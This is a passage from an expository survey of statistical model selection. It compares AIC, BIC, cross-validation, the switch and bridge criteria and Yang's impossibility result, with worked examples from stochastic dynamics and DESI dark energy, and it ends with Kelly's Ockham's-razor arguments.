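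Researchers can make cross-validation consistent by fitting the models to a small share of the data and testing them on the rest. Ding and colleagues state that the test set must grow faster than the set used for fitting. In the zero-mean example, a researcher who has 10,000 measurements and makes a single even split picks the free-mean model in about 35% of samples. Fitting to 100 measurements and testing on the other 9,900 lowers this to about 6%. Estimating the unneeded mean from fewer data makes the free-mean model predict worse, and a large test set makes the difference easy to detect. But a researcher who fits to only 100 measurements will also miss small real effects.

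### Replies to the raven example

In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian Leave-one-out Cross-Validation for Model Selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) first object that nobody should use leave-one-out scores this way. Gronau and Wagenmakers cite two papers by Vehtari and colleagues, neither of which recommends those weights. Vehtari and colleagues prefer *stacking*, which chooses the mixture of the models' predictions with the best leave-one-out score. If the law's weight is w, the mixture predicts each raven with probability w + (1 − w) · n/(n + 1). This is highest at w = 1, so stacking gives the law all the weight.

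Stacking gives the law that all ravens are black a weight of 1 whether it has seen two black ravens or two thousand. Vehtari and colleagues concede that this may look suspicious, and attribute it to the assumption behind all cross-validation, that the existing data represent the future. If 1 raven in 100 were white, a sample of 20 would still be all black 82% of the time, and stacking would then give a false law a weight of 1. They consider this a real limitation of the method, and a more instructive one than the limit of 0.731.

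Vehtari and colleagues' second objection is that consistency matters only if one of the candidates is true, which they think is almost never so in practice. They also point out that nested models stop being distinct as data accumulate. After many tosses of a fair coin, the larger model, which estimates the chance of heads, puts nearly all its probability close to one half. They see little difference between reporting that the coin is fair and reporting that its chance of heads is about 0.5. When two models make similar predictions, Vehtari and colleagues would typically use the larger one to avoid understating the uncertainty.

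In the same exchange, Navarro gives an example that counts against the Bayes factor, in which a single failure rules out a nearly true law. After 99 black ravens, the Bayes factor in favour of the law that all ravens are black is 100, but one white raven reduces it to 0. Support that grows without limit is desirable if the law may be exactly true, but much less so if the law is only a good approximation.

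In *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers remain unpersuaded. They describe further limitations of stacking and conclude that leave-one-out methods fit poorly with what mathematical psychologists want to know. The disagreement is largely about aims. An estimate of "about 0.5" is enough to predict people's next thousand guesses about a hidden picture, but a psychologist who asks whether they can guess better than chance wants to know whether the probability is exactly one half.

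### Forster's defence of AIC

Malcolm Forster has defended AIC along similar lines. A rule meant for predictive accuracy should converge on the most accurate hypothesis, and in Forster's view AIC does this even when it keeps an idle parameter.

The normal example supports his claim. When the true mean is 0 and AIC selects the free-mean model, the researcher predicts with the sample average, which in those samples lies on average 1.87 standard errors from zero. That distance is 0.19 with 100 measurements and 0.019 with 10,000. The selected distribution therefore gets arbitrarily close to the true one as data accumulate. AIC still does not reliably select the true model, because its chance of selecting the free-mean model stays at 0.157. The free-mean model is not false, however, since it contains the true distribution.

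The defence succeeds for a researcher who only wants predictions, but convergence is easy to achieve. Always estimating the mean, without comparing the models, also converges on the truth, with an expected squared error of 1/n. When the true mean is 0, AIC reduces this error to 0.57/n, while BIC reduces it to 0.20/n at n = 100 and 0.027/n at n = 10,000 because it more often settles on exactly zero. At n = 10,000, AIC's error is tiny but about 21 times larger than BIC's.

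Whether to count such differences in prediction error is partly a matter of convention. Ding and colleagues compare a true time-series model with two parameters to a larger one with three. The ratio of the true model's total prediction error to the larger model's approaches 1 as data accumulate, because nearly all of the error comes from noise in each new observation. After subtracting that noise, which no model could predict, the ratio approaches 2/3.

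Forster's argument also doesn't help a scientist who wants to interpret the parameters. A biologist who uses AIC to decide whether a gene affects a disease will include an irrelevant gene about one time in six, whatever the size of the study, and its estimated effect will be small but not zero. Ding and colleagues warn that a model chosen for prediction may have beaten several close competitors only by luck. This doesn't harm prediction, but it can make interpretation severely misleading.

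### When BIC drops a useful parameter

BIC can select the worse predictor even when data are plentiful. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* (Findley, 1991) describes pairs of regression models in which the larger model's improvement in fit stays bounded however long the data series. BIC's penalty for the extra parameters grows without limit, so the probability that it selects the smaller model tends to 1. Yet the larger model would predict a repetition of the same experiment better.

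For example, suppose a drug raises a daily measurement by 2 standard deviations of the noise on the first day, 1 on the second, 0.5 on the third, and so on. A researcher who knows this pattern of decay but not the size of the effect compares a model that estimates the size with one that assumes no effect. Over any long series, the squared effects add up to 5.33, so leaving the drug out adds that much to the total squared error when the experiment is repeated, while estimating its effect adds only 1.

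| Days recorded | Probability that AIC keeps the drug | Probability that BIC keeps the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Here the model with the drug is true, but BIC increasingly favors the false model without it as data accumulate. The proofs that BIC is consistent assume that new observations keep adding information about every parameter. After the first week or so, these observations add almost no information about the drug, but BIC's penalty for including it rises with each one.

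### Recovering known equations

When a model has one unneeded parameter, AIC wrongly keeps it in about one sample in six. Scientists searching for the laws of a system often have dozens of candidate terms, which makes errors more likely. Gerardos and Ronceray (2025), in *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, tested this on *stochastic differential equations*, which describe how a quantity changes over time under regular forces and random noise. They simulated systems with known equations, built a library of possible terms for each, and recorded how often a selection rule recovered exactly the right set.

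*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos, 2025) gives the sizes of three of the problems. The probabilities in the last column follow from the chi-squared distribution, under the simplifying assumption that the superfluous terms are independent.

| System | Candidate terms | True terms | Probability that AIC adds at least one superfluous term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz model, a chaotic system of three variables | 30 | 7 | 0.98 |
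| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, ten linked variables that noise disturbs and forces pull back | 110 | 19 | above 0.999 |
| Lotka-Volterra model, seven interacting species | 56 | 32 | 0.98 |

In the simulations, which had many candidate terms, AIC failed to recover the true equations even from long recordings. Cross-validation never found the exact equations of any of these systems, whether Gerardos and Ronceray divided the recordings into two parts or ten. It typically kept about twice as many terms as the true equations contain. The extra terms also made predictions worse. Gerardos reports that the equations chosen by AIC and cross-validation predicted new recordings better than the full library did, but worse than the true equations.

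BIC eventually recovered the equations, but slowly. For these systems, Gerardos and Ronceray base its penalty on the length of the recording, τ, instead of the number of data points, because sampling the same recording more often adds points but little information about the forces. At τ = 10,000, BIC keeps any given superfluous term with probability 0.0024. The ten-variable system has 91 such terms, so the chance of keeping at least one is still about 20%.

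Gerardos and Ronceray therefore propose a criterion whose penalty grows with the size of the library. On the AIC scale, the penalty per parameter is 2 ln(n₀/p), where n₀ is the number of candidate terms and p is roughly the researcher's accepted probability of including a superfluous term. With 110 candidates and p = 0.001, the penalty is 23.2, against 2 for AIC and 9.2 for BIC at τ = 10,000. Given enough data, the criterion recovered the exact equations in more than 99.9% of cases, and it usually needed shorter recordings than BIC did. It is not strictly selection consistent, because the researcher fixes p in advance, so the probability of error never falls to zero.

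The high penalty is a disadvantage when data are short, and the criterion selects no terms from very short recordings. At intermediate lengths, BIC sometimes predicted better, and it was also more likely to find the true equations for the Lorenz and Lotka-Volterra systems. These tests all assume that the library contains the true terms, which Gerardos calls an idealization that most real applications probably violate.

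### Is dark energy changing?

Cosmologists face the choice between AIC and BIC without knowing which model is true. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, has a constant density. A rival model extends the standard one with two parameters that let dark energy change over time. In March 2025 the collaboration that runs the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported that the rival fitted better. Combined with the cosmic microwave background and a catalogue of supernovae, the survey's data favoured changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the catalogue.

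These figures can be converted into AIC and BIC scores. For two extra parameters, a chi-squared variable exceeds Δ with probability e^(−Δ/2). A result of 2.8 standard deviations has a probability of 0.0051, so the improvement in fit, Δ, is about 10.6. The penalty for the two parameters is 4 under AIC and 2 ln(n) under BIC, which is about 15 if n is the number of supernovae in the catalogue. In the table, a positive number favours dark energy that changes over time.

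| Supernova catalogue | Standard deviations | Improvement in fit | AIC's verdict | BIC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+, about 1,550 supernovae | 2.8 | 10.6 | +6.6 | −4.1 |
| Dark Energy Survey, about 1,800 supernovae | 4.2 | 21.1 | +17.1 | +6.1 |
| Dark Energy Survey, recalibrated in late 2025 | 3.2 | 13.2 | +9.2 | −1.8 |

With the Pantheon+ supernova catalogue, a model in which dark energy changes over time scores better than one with constant dark energy on AIC but worse on BIC. With the original Dark Energy Survey catalogue, the changing model scores better on both. After the survey's team recalibrated its supernova measurements, the changing model scored worse on BIC.

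BIC's result also depends on what counts as a data point. DESI condenses its observations of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars into 13 distance measurements, and cosmologists can group supernovae into a few dozen averages without losing much information. If n were 40, the penalty would be 7.4, and BIC would favour dark energy that changes over time in all three rows. The same problem led Gerardos and Ronceray to count recording time instead of data points, but cosmology has no equally obvious unit.

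AIC's tendency to keep unneeded parameters does not explain the result. If dark energy were constant and the stated measurement errors were right, AIC would favor adding the two extra parameters in 13.5% of repetitions, but an improvement in fit as large as 10.6 would occur in only about 0.5%. A more serious concern is that the stated errors may be wrong, since the catalogues combine supernovae that different telescopes observed over decades. Both criteria take the measurement errors as given, so a calibration flaw that makes constant dark energy fit badly would count as evidence for change under either one. Collecting more supernovae with the same flaw would strengthen that false evidence, and eventually BIC would also select the wrong model.

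## Can one selection rule serve both aims?

A cosmologist whose data favour changing dark energy under AIC but constant dark energy under BIC might want a rule that finds the true model as reliably as BIC and predicts as well as AIC. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no such rule exists if predicting well means keeping the error small whatever the truth is.

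### The worst case

In the normal-mean example, always using the average of the n measurements gives an expected squared error of 1/n, whatever the true mean is. First choosing between the zero-mean and free-mean models gives a smaller error for some true means and a larger one for others. A method's *worst-case error* is its largest expected squared error over all possible true means. No method has a worst-case error below 1/n, and a method is *minimax-rate optimal* if its worst-case error stays below some fixed multiple of 1/n however large n becomes.

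The normal distribution gives the multiples for AIC and BIC.

| Number of measurements | Worst-case error under AIC, as a multiple of 1/n | Worst-case error under BIC, as a multiple of 1/n | True mean at which BIC does worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.82 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 5.16 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.65 | 7.71 | 0.0034 |

AIC estimates the mean as zero unless the sample mean is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. This threshold is the same at every sample size, so AIC's worst-case error stays a fixed multiple of the standard error. BIC's threshold, also measured in standard errors, rises as √ln(n). When the true mean is near that threshold, BIC estimates it as zero in about half of all samples, and the resulting error grows with the threshold.

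Yang showed that, like BIC, every selection-consistent rule in linear regression fails to achieve the minimax rate for estimating the average of y at each x, even if its penalty adapts to the data. Bayesian model averaging, which weights the models' predictions by their posterior probabilities, does too.

The conflict also arises outside regression. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves this for deciding whether data come from one population or a mixture of two. The worst-case error of a rule modelled on AIC stays within a fixed multiple of 1/n, while that of any consistent rule exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows without limit as the sample size n increases.

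### Why every consistent rule fails somewhere

The simplest proof sets the true mean to c/√n for some fixed c. The mean and the standard error then shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the mean is always c standard errors from zero. A sample of a million is therefore no better than a sample of a hundred at distinguishing the mean from zero.

When c = 3, the best possible test must distinguish a mean of zero from a mean three standard errors above zero. If the test is allowed to report a false effect in 5% of samples when the mean is zero, it detects the real effect in 91% of samples. If it is allowed to do so in only 1 sample in 1,000, it detects the effect in 46%, and at 1 in a million, in only 4%. A consistent rule's rate of false reports must tend to zero as n grows, so its chance of detecting the effect also tends to zero, and in large samples it almost always chooses "mean = 0".

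The squared error is then c²/n, compared with 1/n for plain estimation. It is 9/n when c is 3 and 100/n when c is 10. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no fixed multiple of 1/n bounds the worst-case error.

Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, apply this argument to linear regression. They also extend it beyond squared error, showing that for any loss function applied to errors measured in standard errors, the worst-case average loss of a consistent rule tends to the function's highest possible value.

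The theorem concerns the limit of infinite data, which BIC approaches very slowly. BIC would regularly miss an effect of 10 standard errors only once its threshold had risen to that level, which takes more than 10⁴³ measurements. For realistic samples, BIC's consistency comes with a worst-case error about 3 to 8 times that of plain estimation.

### Are the bad cases pathological?

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, accept the theorem but think it has little bearing on selection rules. They first object to proofs that hold c fixed. For any one c, the error tends to c²/n, a fixed multiple of 1/n, so the rule attains the minimax rate along that sequence of means. This is correct, but the rule still misses the minimax rate overall. The worst-case error at sample size n is at least as large as the error at every c, so for any c it exceeds c²/n once n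 is large enough.

Casella and Consonni's second, more substantial objection concerns the coefficient values used in Yang's proof. The proof sets the true coefficient at half the rule's detection threshold, where the rule almost always misses it. If the coefficient were 10% above the threshold, the rule would eventually find it almost every time, and the excess error would disappear. Casella and Consonni conclude that the troublesome values are extreme, even pathological, and that statisticians should leave them out when judging selection rules. If those values are excluded, a rule can be consistent and also attain the minimax rate.

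With 10,000 measurements, BIC's error exceeds that of plain estimation by more than 5% only when the true mean is between about 0.01 and 0.06 (or the corresponding negative values). This range is narrow, but real effects may well fall in it. Researchers often plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect at the 5% significance level, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. That is close to BIC's worst case at 10,000 measurements, which is an effect of 2.9 standard errors.

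### Estimates made after selection

Many researchers select a model and then report its estimates as if they had never considered another. Some statisticians defended this practice for consistent rules by citing the *oracle property*, meaning that in large samples the estimates behave as they would if we knew in advance which parameters are zero. Leeb and Pötscher regard this as too good to be true. The property holds for each fixed true parameter value, but the sample size it requires grows without limit as that value approaches zero. So at any sample size, there are true values for which it fails.

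They compare such estimates with an old textbook example, Hodges' estimator. It equals the sample average if that average is further than n^(−1/4) from zero, and equals zero otherwise. With enough data, it does as well as the average for any fixed nonzero mean and far better when the mean is exactly zero. With 10,000 measurements, though, the cut-off is 0.1, or 10 standard errors. If the true mean is 0.05, the estimator is almost always zero, and its squared error is 25 times that of the average.

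BIC has a similar but milder effect. Suppose the true mean is 0.028 and a researcher has 10,000 measurements. In 59% of samples, BIC selects the zero-mean model and the researcher reports no effect. In the other 41%, the estimate averages 0.038, a third too high, because BIC rejects the zero-mean model only when the sample average is high. The estimates fall into two clusters, one at zero and one above the truth, while the usual formulas assume a single bell curve centred on the truth.

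The problem is worse for smaller effects. If the true mean is 0.01, BIC selects the free-mean model in about 2% of samples, and the conventional 95% confidence interval excludes the true mean in every one of those samples.

The problem also arises when researchers select only among background variables. Someone estimating the effect of a drug might always keep the drug in the model and let BIC decide whether to adjust for age. If age is related both to taking the drug and to the outcome, dropping it distorts the estimate for the drug. Leeb and Pötscher report that when the selection rule is consistent, the worst-case error of the estimate of interest again grows without bound relative to plain estimation.

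Simulations can easily miss this. One popular method sets small regression coefficients to exactly zero, and its inventors tested it with only one set of true coefficients. Leeb and Pötscher repeated their eight-predictor simulation with slightly different true coefficients. When tuned to identify which coefficients are zero, the method could do much worse than ordinary least squares, and its worst-case performance declined as the sample grew.

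### Switching models as data accumulate

One way to soften the conflict starts from the observation that the best predictor usually changes with sample size. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) illustrates this with Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the one before it, and another from the two before it. The second has many more probabilities to learn, so the first predicts better for about 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of some 40,000 bits of log-likelihood. The second predicts better from then on, but doesn't make up the lead until about character 310,000. Bayesian model averaging weights the models by their total scores, so for those 210,000 characters its predictions stay close to those of the first model, even though the second now predicts better.

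As in the black ravens example, the complex model's poor early predictions keep counting against it. The *switch distribution* avoids this by giving prior probabilities to sequences of models, such as "the first model up to character 100,000, then the second". On the novel, it starts following the second model almost as soon as that model predicts better. Van Erven and colleagues prove that selection based on the switch distribution is consistent under broad conditions, and that in several settings its predictions improve at the best possible rate.

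This appears to contradict Yang's result, but the two results measure error differently. van Erven and colleagues fix the truth and add up the errors over all sample sizes from 1 to n. Yang measures the error at a single sample size and lets the worst-case truth change with the sample size. For example, a true mean of 0.029 is BIC's worst case at 10,000 measurements but does little harm at a million. van Erven and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that this difference explains why both results can hold. Their method gives up a guarantee about the predictions made at any particular sample size.

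It is also awkward for Bayesians, because someone who really believed the priors in the Dorian Gray example would have to give a probability of at most 2^(−40,000) to the switch distribution beating model averaging by that margin. Some Bayesians replied that the models must then be bad and should be replaced with better ones. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable but say that people have to work with wrong models all the time and should use them as well as they can.

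van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, later calculated what a simplified version, the *switch criterion*, loses at a single sample size. It compares a small model with a composite that predicts with the small model up to some point and with the larger one afterwards, averaged over possible switching points. If the composite gives the data a higher probability, the researcher selects the larger model. For a broad class of distributions that includes the normal and the coin toss, the criterion is consistent, and its worst-case error is at most of the order of ln(ln n)/n. For BIC the order is ln(n)/n. At n = 10,000, ln(n) is 9.2 and ln(ln n) is 2.2, and even at a billion ln(ln n) is only 3.0.

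The double logarithm arises because the improvement in fit from an unneeded parameter fluctuates as a researcher adds observations to a data set, and its occasional peaks grow in proportion to ln(ln n). *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) gives a bound of this order for factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. The peaks eventually exceed AIC's constant penalty, but BIC's penalty grows much faster than they do.

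The Hannan-Quinn criterion, an older rule, uses a penalty that grows only as fast as the peaks do, at slightly more than 2 ln(ln n) per parameter on the AIC scale. Van der Pas and Grünwald find that its worst-case error is of the same order as the switch criterion's. In the normal example with 10,000 measurements, its worst-case error is about 2.7/n, roughly half of BIC's. But it adopts an idle parameter in about 3.5% of samples, compared with 0.24% for BIC.

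The switch criterion also limits the rate of false alarms, no matter when the researcher stops collecting data, if the smaller model is a single hypothesis, such as that a coin is fair. If the coin is fair, the chance that the criterion's ratio of probabilities ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Ordinary significance tests lack this protection, and van der Pas and Grünwald cite a survey in which about 55% of psychologists admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. If the smaller model has parameters of its own, the switch criterion's protection is much weaker.

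### Letting the data choose between AIC and BIC

Another approach is to use the data to choose between AIC and BIC. As the sample grows, AIC comes to predict as well as the best candidate when the true distribution lies outside every candidate and ever larger models approach it, and BIC does so when one of the candidates is true. Liu and Yang's *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2011) proposes a *parametricness index* to tell these situations apart. The researcher selects a model, drops each of its terms in turn, and measures how much worse the best of the reduced models scores.

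In the simplest version, with noise of variance 1, a model's score is its sum of squared residuals minus the number of observations n, plus ln(n) for each term. Suppose a model with three terms has a sum of squares of 1,000 on 1,000 observations, so it scores 20.7. If removing the least useful term raises the sum of squares by 100, the reduced model scores 113.8, and the index is the ratio of the two scores, 113.8/20.7, or 5.5. If removal raises the sum by only 10, the index is 1.15. As data accumulate, the index tends to infinity when a candidate is true, and to 1 in typical cases where none is. A researcher can therefore use BIC when the index is high and AIC when it is close to 1, and in the limit do as well as the better of the two in either situation.

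This doesn't overturn Yang's theorem, because the guarantee applies to each fixed truth, not to the worst case at each sample size. The proof also assumes that every true term's contribution to the fit grows faster than √n. In the hard case, where a coefficient equals c/√n, that contribution stays at about c² as n grows, so the assumption excludes the cases that the theorem depends on.

The *bridge criterion* combines AIC and BIC in a single formula. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2015) developed it in *Bridging AIC and BIC* for time-series models that predict each value from the previous L values. AIC and BIC each apply the same penalty to every extra term, but the bridge criterion's penalty shrinks with each successive term. On the AIC scale, the penalty for the k-th term is 2M/k, where M grows slowly with the sample. In a version that Ding and colleagues tested, M is about 5.7 for 1,000 observations,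 so the penalty is 11.4 for the first term, 5.7 for the second and 2.3 for the fifth. The penalty per term is 6.9 under BIC and 2 under AIC. If the true model is small, the high early penalties stop the rule from adding unnecessary terms. If no finite model is true, the best one keeps growing with the data and soon reaches sizes at which the penalty for extra terms is small.

Ding and colleagues simulated 1,000 time series at each of several lengths from a two-term model whose second coefficient is only 0.09. The table shows how often each rule chose exactly two terms.

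| Observations | Second coefficient, in standard errors | AIC | BIC | Bridge criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 292 | 135 | 151 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 558 | 333 | 372 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 677 | 589 | 619 |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 720 | 999 | 949 |

AIC does best until the coefficient is far from zero, then stops improving because it keeps adding unnecessary terms. The bridge criterion stays close to BIC throughout. For prediction, Ding and colleagues compared a one-term true model, with a coefficient of 0.9, to a process that no finite model of this kind can match. The figures are average prediction errors above the unavoidable noise, multiplied by 1,000.

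| True process | Observations | AIC | BIC | Bridge criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term | 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| One term | 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Infinitely many terms | 1,000 | 14.6 | 22.1 | 14.6 |
| Infinitely many terms | 10,000 | 2.02 | 3.19 | 2.02 |

The bridge criterion comes close to the better rule in both situations. It also did about as well as AIC, and generally better than BIC, at predicting 80 years of monthly sea temperatures in the El Niño region of the Pacific. But the simulated one-term model has a coefficient large enough for any rule to detect. None of these prediction experiments includes a small true model whose last coefficient is barely detectable, the case in which a consistent rule must predict worse.

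More recently, *A Unified Descriptive-Complexity Framework for Model Selection under Correlated Designs* (2026) seeks the same combination for large sets of correlated predictors. Its criterion is meant to be selection consistent and to limit how much worse its predictions can be than the best candidate's when every candidate is false. Where Yang's theorem applies, no consistent rule of this kind can achieve the minimax rate.

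### Can the data show whether the truth is on the list?

Adaptive rules use the data, instead of the researcher's opinion, to judge the candidate models. Liu and Yang complain that statisticians otherwise choose AIC or BIC on faith, depending on whether they believe a finite model could be true. Sterner and Lidgard, in *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection*, doubt that data can always replace this faith. They describe a *problem of unequal evidence*, in which scientists may share the same data and candidate models but disagree about whether the candidates include the true distribution. These scientists then have reason to use different selection methods, which can favour different models.

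Their example comes from palaeobiology. Researchers have measured traits such as the curvature of mollusc shells and the width of mammal molars in several hundred fossil lineages, across successive layers of rock. They want to know whether each trait stayed roughly constant, changed steadily in one direction or wandered at random. The answers bear on punctuated equilibrium, the theory that most evolutionary change happens in short bursts when species split. Since 2006, many researchers have chosen among the three patterns with a version of AIC. Others also test whether the best model's assumptions fit the data, or insist on controlling the false-positive rate.

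Sterner and Lidgard trace this variety partly to different views of the models. One researcher considers the model of constancy an accurate but coarse description of some lineages, while others treat all the models as first approximations. The methods give conflicting results for particular traits, but nobody knows how much this affects the larger debate about bursts.

Sterner and Lidgard distinguish four positions on the true distribution. It may belong to one of the candidate models, belong to some other finite model that nobody has yet proposed, be only the limit of an infinite sequence of models, or lie beyond any such sequence. Data can count against some of these positions, but the evidence can be inconclusive, as when a test gives a p-value of 0.06 against a threshold of 0.05, or a parametricness index is neither high nor close to 1. In such cases, they argue, general beliefs about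 whether nature is simple or complex legitimately influence the choice of method, and so the result.

Liu and Yang would partly avoid the problem by asking only whether one model clearly stands out at the present sample size. If one does, they call the case "practically parametric", whether or not that model is true. They regard finite and infinite models as simplifications alike, so they see little sense in accepting one kind and rejecting the other on principle. This is a sensible policy for prediction, but it means that a high index is no evidence that the selected model is true. Sterner and Lidgard accordingly note that the index cannot distinguish between their four positions.

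The difficulty can arise even when researchers agree about the candidates. In the normal-mean example, everyone can agree that the free-mean model contains the true distribution, and the only open question is whether the mean is exactly zero or just small. If the sample average lies two standard errors from zero, AIC selects the free-mean model, while BIC selects the zero-mean model if there are more than about 55 measurements. A researcher who expects many tiny effects can defend AIC's choice, and one who expects most effects to be exactly zero can defend BIC's. Four times as many measurements would double a real effect's distance from zero in standard errors and might settle this case, but an effect half the size would then be just as hard to judge.

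## Can a preference for simple models help to find the truth?

A researcher who assumes that an effect is zero until the data rule this out is following *Ockham's razor*, the advice to choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence. The philosopher Kevin Kelly (2004), in *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth*, compares the rule to a thermometer stuck on one reading. The thermometer is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Ockham's razor likewise favours simplicity whether the truth is simple or complex, so it is hard to see how it could help anyone find the true theory.

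### Why Kelly rejects the usual defences

One common defence of simple models is that they predict better. Kelly calls this a bait-and-switch, because it replaces the aim of finding the true theory with that of predicting well. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, adds that even if God told a researcher the true model, a simpler false one might still give better estimates, as the zero-mean model does in small samples. Better estimates are therefore a reason to use the simpler model but not to believe it. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, also object that this defence depends on noise in the data, while Ockham's razor seems just as compelling when there is none.

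Sober would accept most of this, since he uses the same feature of Akaike's framework to defend instrumentalism. The objection applies only to people who treat predictive accuracy as a sign that a simple theory is true.

Bayesians have another defence of simplicity. Suppose a simple theory can be true in only one way and a complex theory in ten. We give each theory a prior probability of 0.5 and divide the complex theory's equally among its ten versions, so each version starts with 0.05. If the data fit the simple theory and exactly one version of the complex theory equally well, the simple theory ends up ten times as probable. BIC's penalty arises in a similar way. But the argument gets its preference for simplicity from the priors. Kelly replies that we could equally have given all eleven possibilities the same prior probability, which would have removed the simple theory's advantage.

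BIC finds the true model in the end, but this does not show that its preference for simple models helps to find the truth. A rule that insisted on a parabola for the first thousand measurements and used BIC afterwards would also be selection consistent. In Kelly's view, a bias does not help us find the truth just because we eventually overcome it, any more than a flat tyre helps us get to work because we can fix it.

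### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly's own answer starts with a lost driver who asks a local resident for directions. The resident sends every stranger to the highway without knowing where any of them is going. This advice helps drivers get home even when home lies in the opposite direction, because anyone who ignores it will probably end up on a bad road and have to turn back.

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, applies this idea to a scientist who wants to know the form of a polynomial law. The measurements are imprecise but have no random error. Each gives a range that certainly contains the true value, and better instruments narrow it. Suppose the law is y = 1 + 0.02x + 0.001x², and the scientist measures y at the whole numbers from −2 to 2.

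| Precision of each measurement | Does a constant fit? | Does a line fit? | Does a parabola fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| ±0.01 | no | yes | yes |
| ±0.001 | no | no | yes |

Kelly uses the word *effect* for data that rule out a simpler form, such as the slope that shows up at ±0.01. A new effect can turn up at any time, and no amount of data can show that none will. If a constant fits the measurements, so does a line with a small enough slope, and if a line fits, so does a parabola with a small enough curvature, however precise the measurements are.

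If the law is a parabola, a scientist who always chooses the simplest form that fits the data will say "constant", then "line", then "parabola", changing her mind twice. If the law is a line, she will change her mind at most once.

Suppose that a colleague says "parabola" from the start, while a constant still fits. If the law is the one above, he is right and may never have to change his mind. But if the measurements get more precise and a constant keeps fitting, at some point he has to switch to "constant", because otherwise he would never find the truth if the law really were constant. His measurements will still be imprecise when he switches, so the law could be a line whose slope is too small to have shown up. If so, he will later have to switch to "line", and by the same reasoning he may then have to switch back to "parabola". He would then have changed his mind three times even though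 his first guess was correct, while the scientist who started with the constant would have done so twice under the same law.

Kelly proves a general version of this. He considers only methods that are sure to reach the true answer eventually, and compares them by how many false answers and reversals they produce and how late the reversals come. A method does as well as any other in the worst case if and only if it follows two rules. It must either choose the simplest theory that fits the data or suspend judgement, and once it has chosen a theory, it must keep it for as long as that theory remains the simplest.

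The theorem assumes that the true law has finitely many effects, that each eventually appears in the data, and that the data never show an effect that doesn't exist. It also compares the methods' worst cases separately for each level of complexity. This is necessary because a law might have any number of effects, which makes the worst case over all laws an unlimited number of reversals for every method.

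The theorem does not show that simplicity leads to fewer reversals on average. Kelly illustrates this with the question of whether any effect will ever appear. One scientist says "no" until an effect appears. Another says "yes" at first, and switches to "no" if nothing has appeared by a certain date. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no effect exists, a 60% chance that one appears before the date, and a 10% chance that one appears later. The first scientist makes 0.7 reversals on average. The second makes one reversal if no effect exists and two if it appears late, for an average of 0.5. Kelly shows that starting with the simple answer is sure to give fewer reversals on average than every such rival only if that answer's prior probability is at least one half, and assuming that would beg the question. This limit matters because many scientists think that effects are almost never exactly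 zero, and they can reasonably expect fewer reversals if they start with the complex answer.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that reversals matter even to someone who cares only about truth, because a true belief isn't knowledge if further true information could force us to abandon it. So the more reversals are still to come, the further we are from knowledge.

### Cycles, random choices and noisy data

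Kelly, Genin and Lin (2016), in *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability*, distinguish *reversals*, in which a scientist replaces a conclusion with one that contradicts it, from *cycles*, in which she returns to a conclusion that she had already rejected. They prove that avoiding cycles as far as possible requires Ockham's razor. The colleague in the example goes through a cycle when he returns to the parabola. Minimising reversals requires patience, which means waiting when several theories are equally simple. If the scientist has measured y only at x = 0 and x = 1, and found a rise of 0.04, then y = 1 + 0.04x and y = 1 + 0.04x² fit equally well. She should wait for a measurement at another value of x, because if she guesses, she may have to reverse her conclusion. These results, like Kelly's original theorem, are for data without random error.

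Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend the theorem to methods that choose their answers partly at random. This extension matters because random choice can improve the worst case in some games. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock can lose every round, but an opponent cannot exploit one who picks at random. The extended theorem shows that randomizing has no such advantage in choosing theories. A scientist who tossed a coin at each stage to decide whether to assert the simplest theory or suspend judgement would only increase the expected number of reversals.

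This theorem covers random methods but still assumes exact data. For noisy data, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson only sketch how the argument might go. A scientist changes her mind "in probability" if her method probably gives one answer at one sample size and a different answer at a larger one. In Kelly's example, BIC is used to decide which of two means are zero when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005 and the noise variance is 1. As the sample grows, BIC selects the answers in order of complexity.

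| Number of measurements | BIC's most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | both means are zero | 0.92 |
| 30,000 | only the second is zero | 0.99 |
| 3,000,000 | neither is zero | above 0.999 |

### Is the parameter exactly zero?

The philosopher Hanti Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, derives a preference for simplicity without counting reversals. He asks whether a parameter θ is exactly zero, when the evidence is a range that certainly contains θ and keeps narrowing but never shrinks to a single point. He then ranks standards for methods of answering this question.

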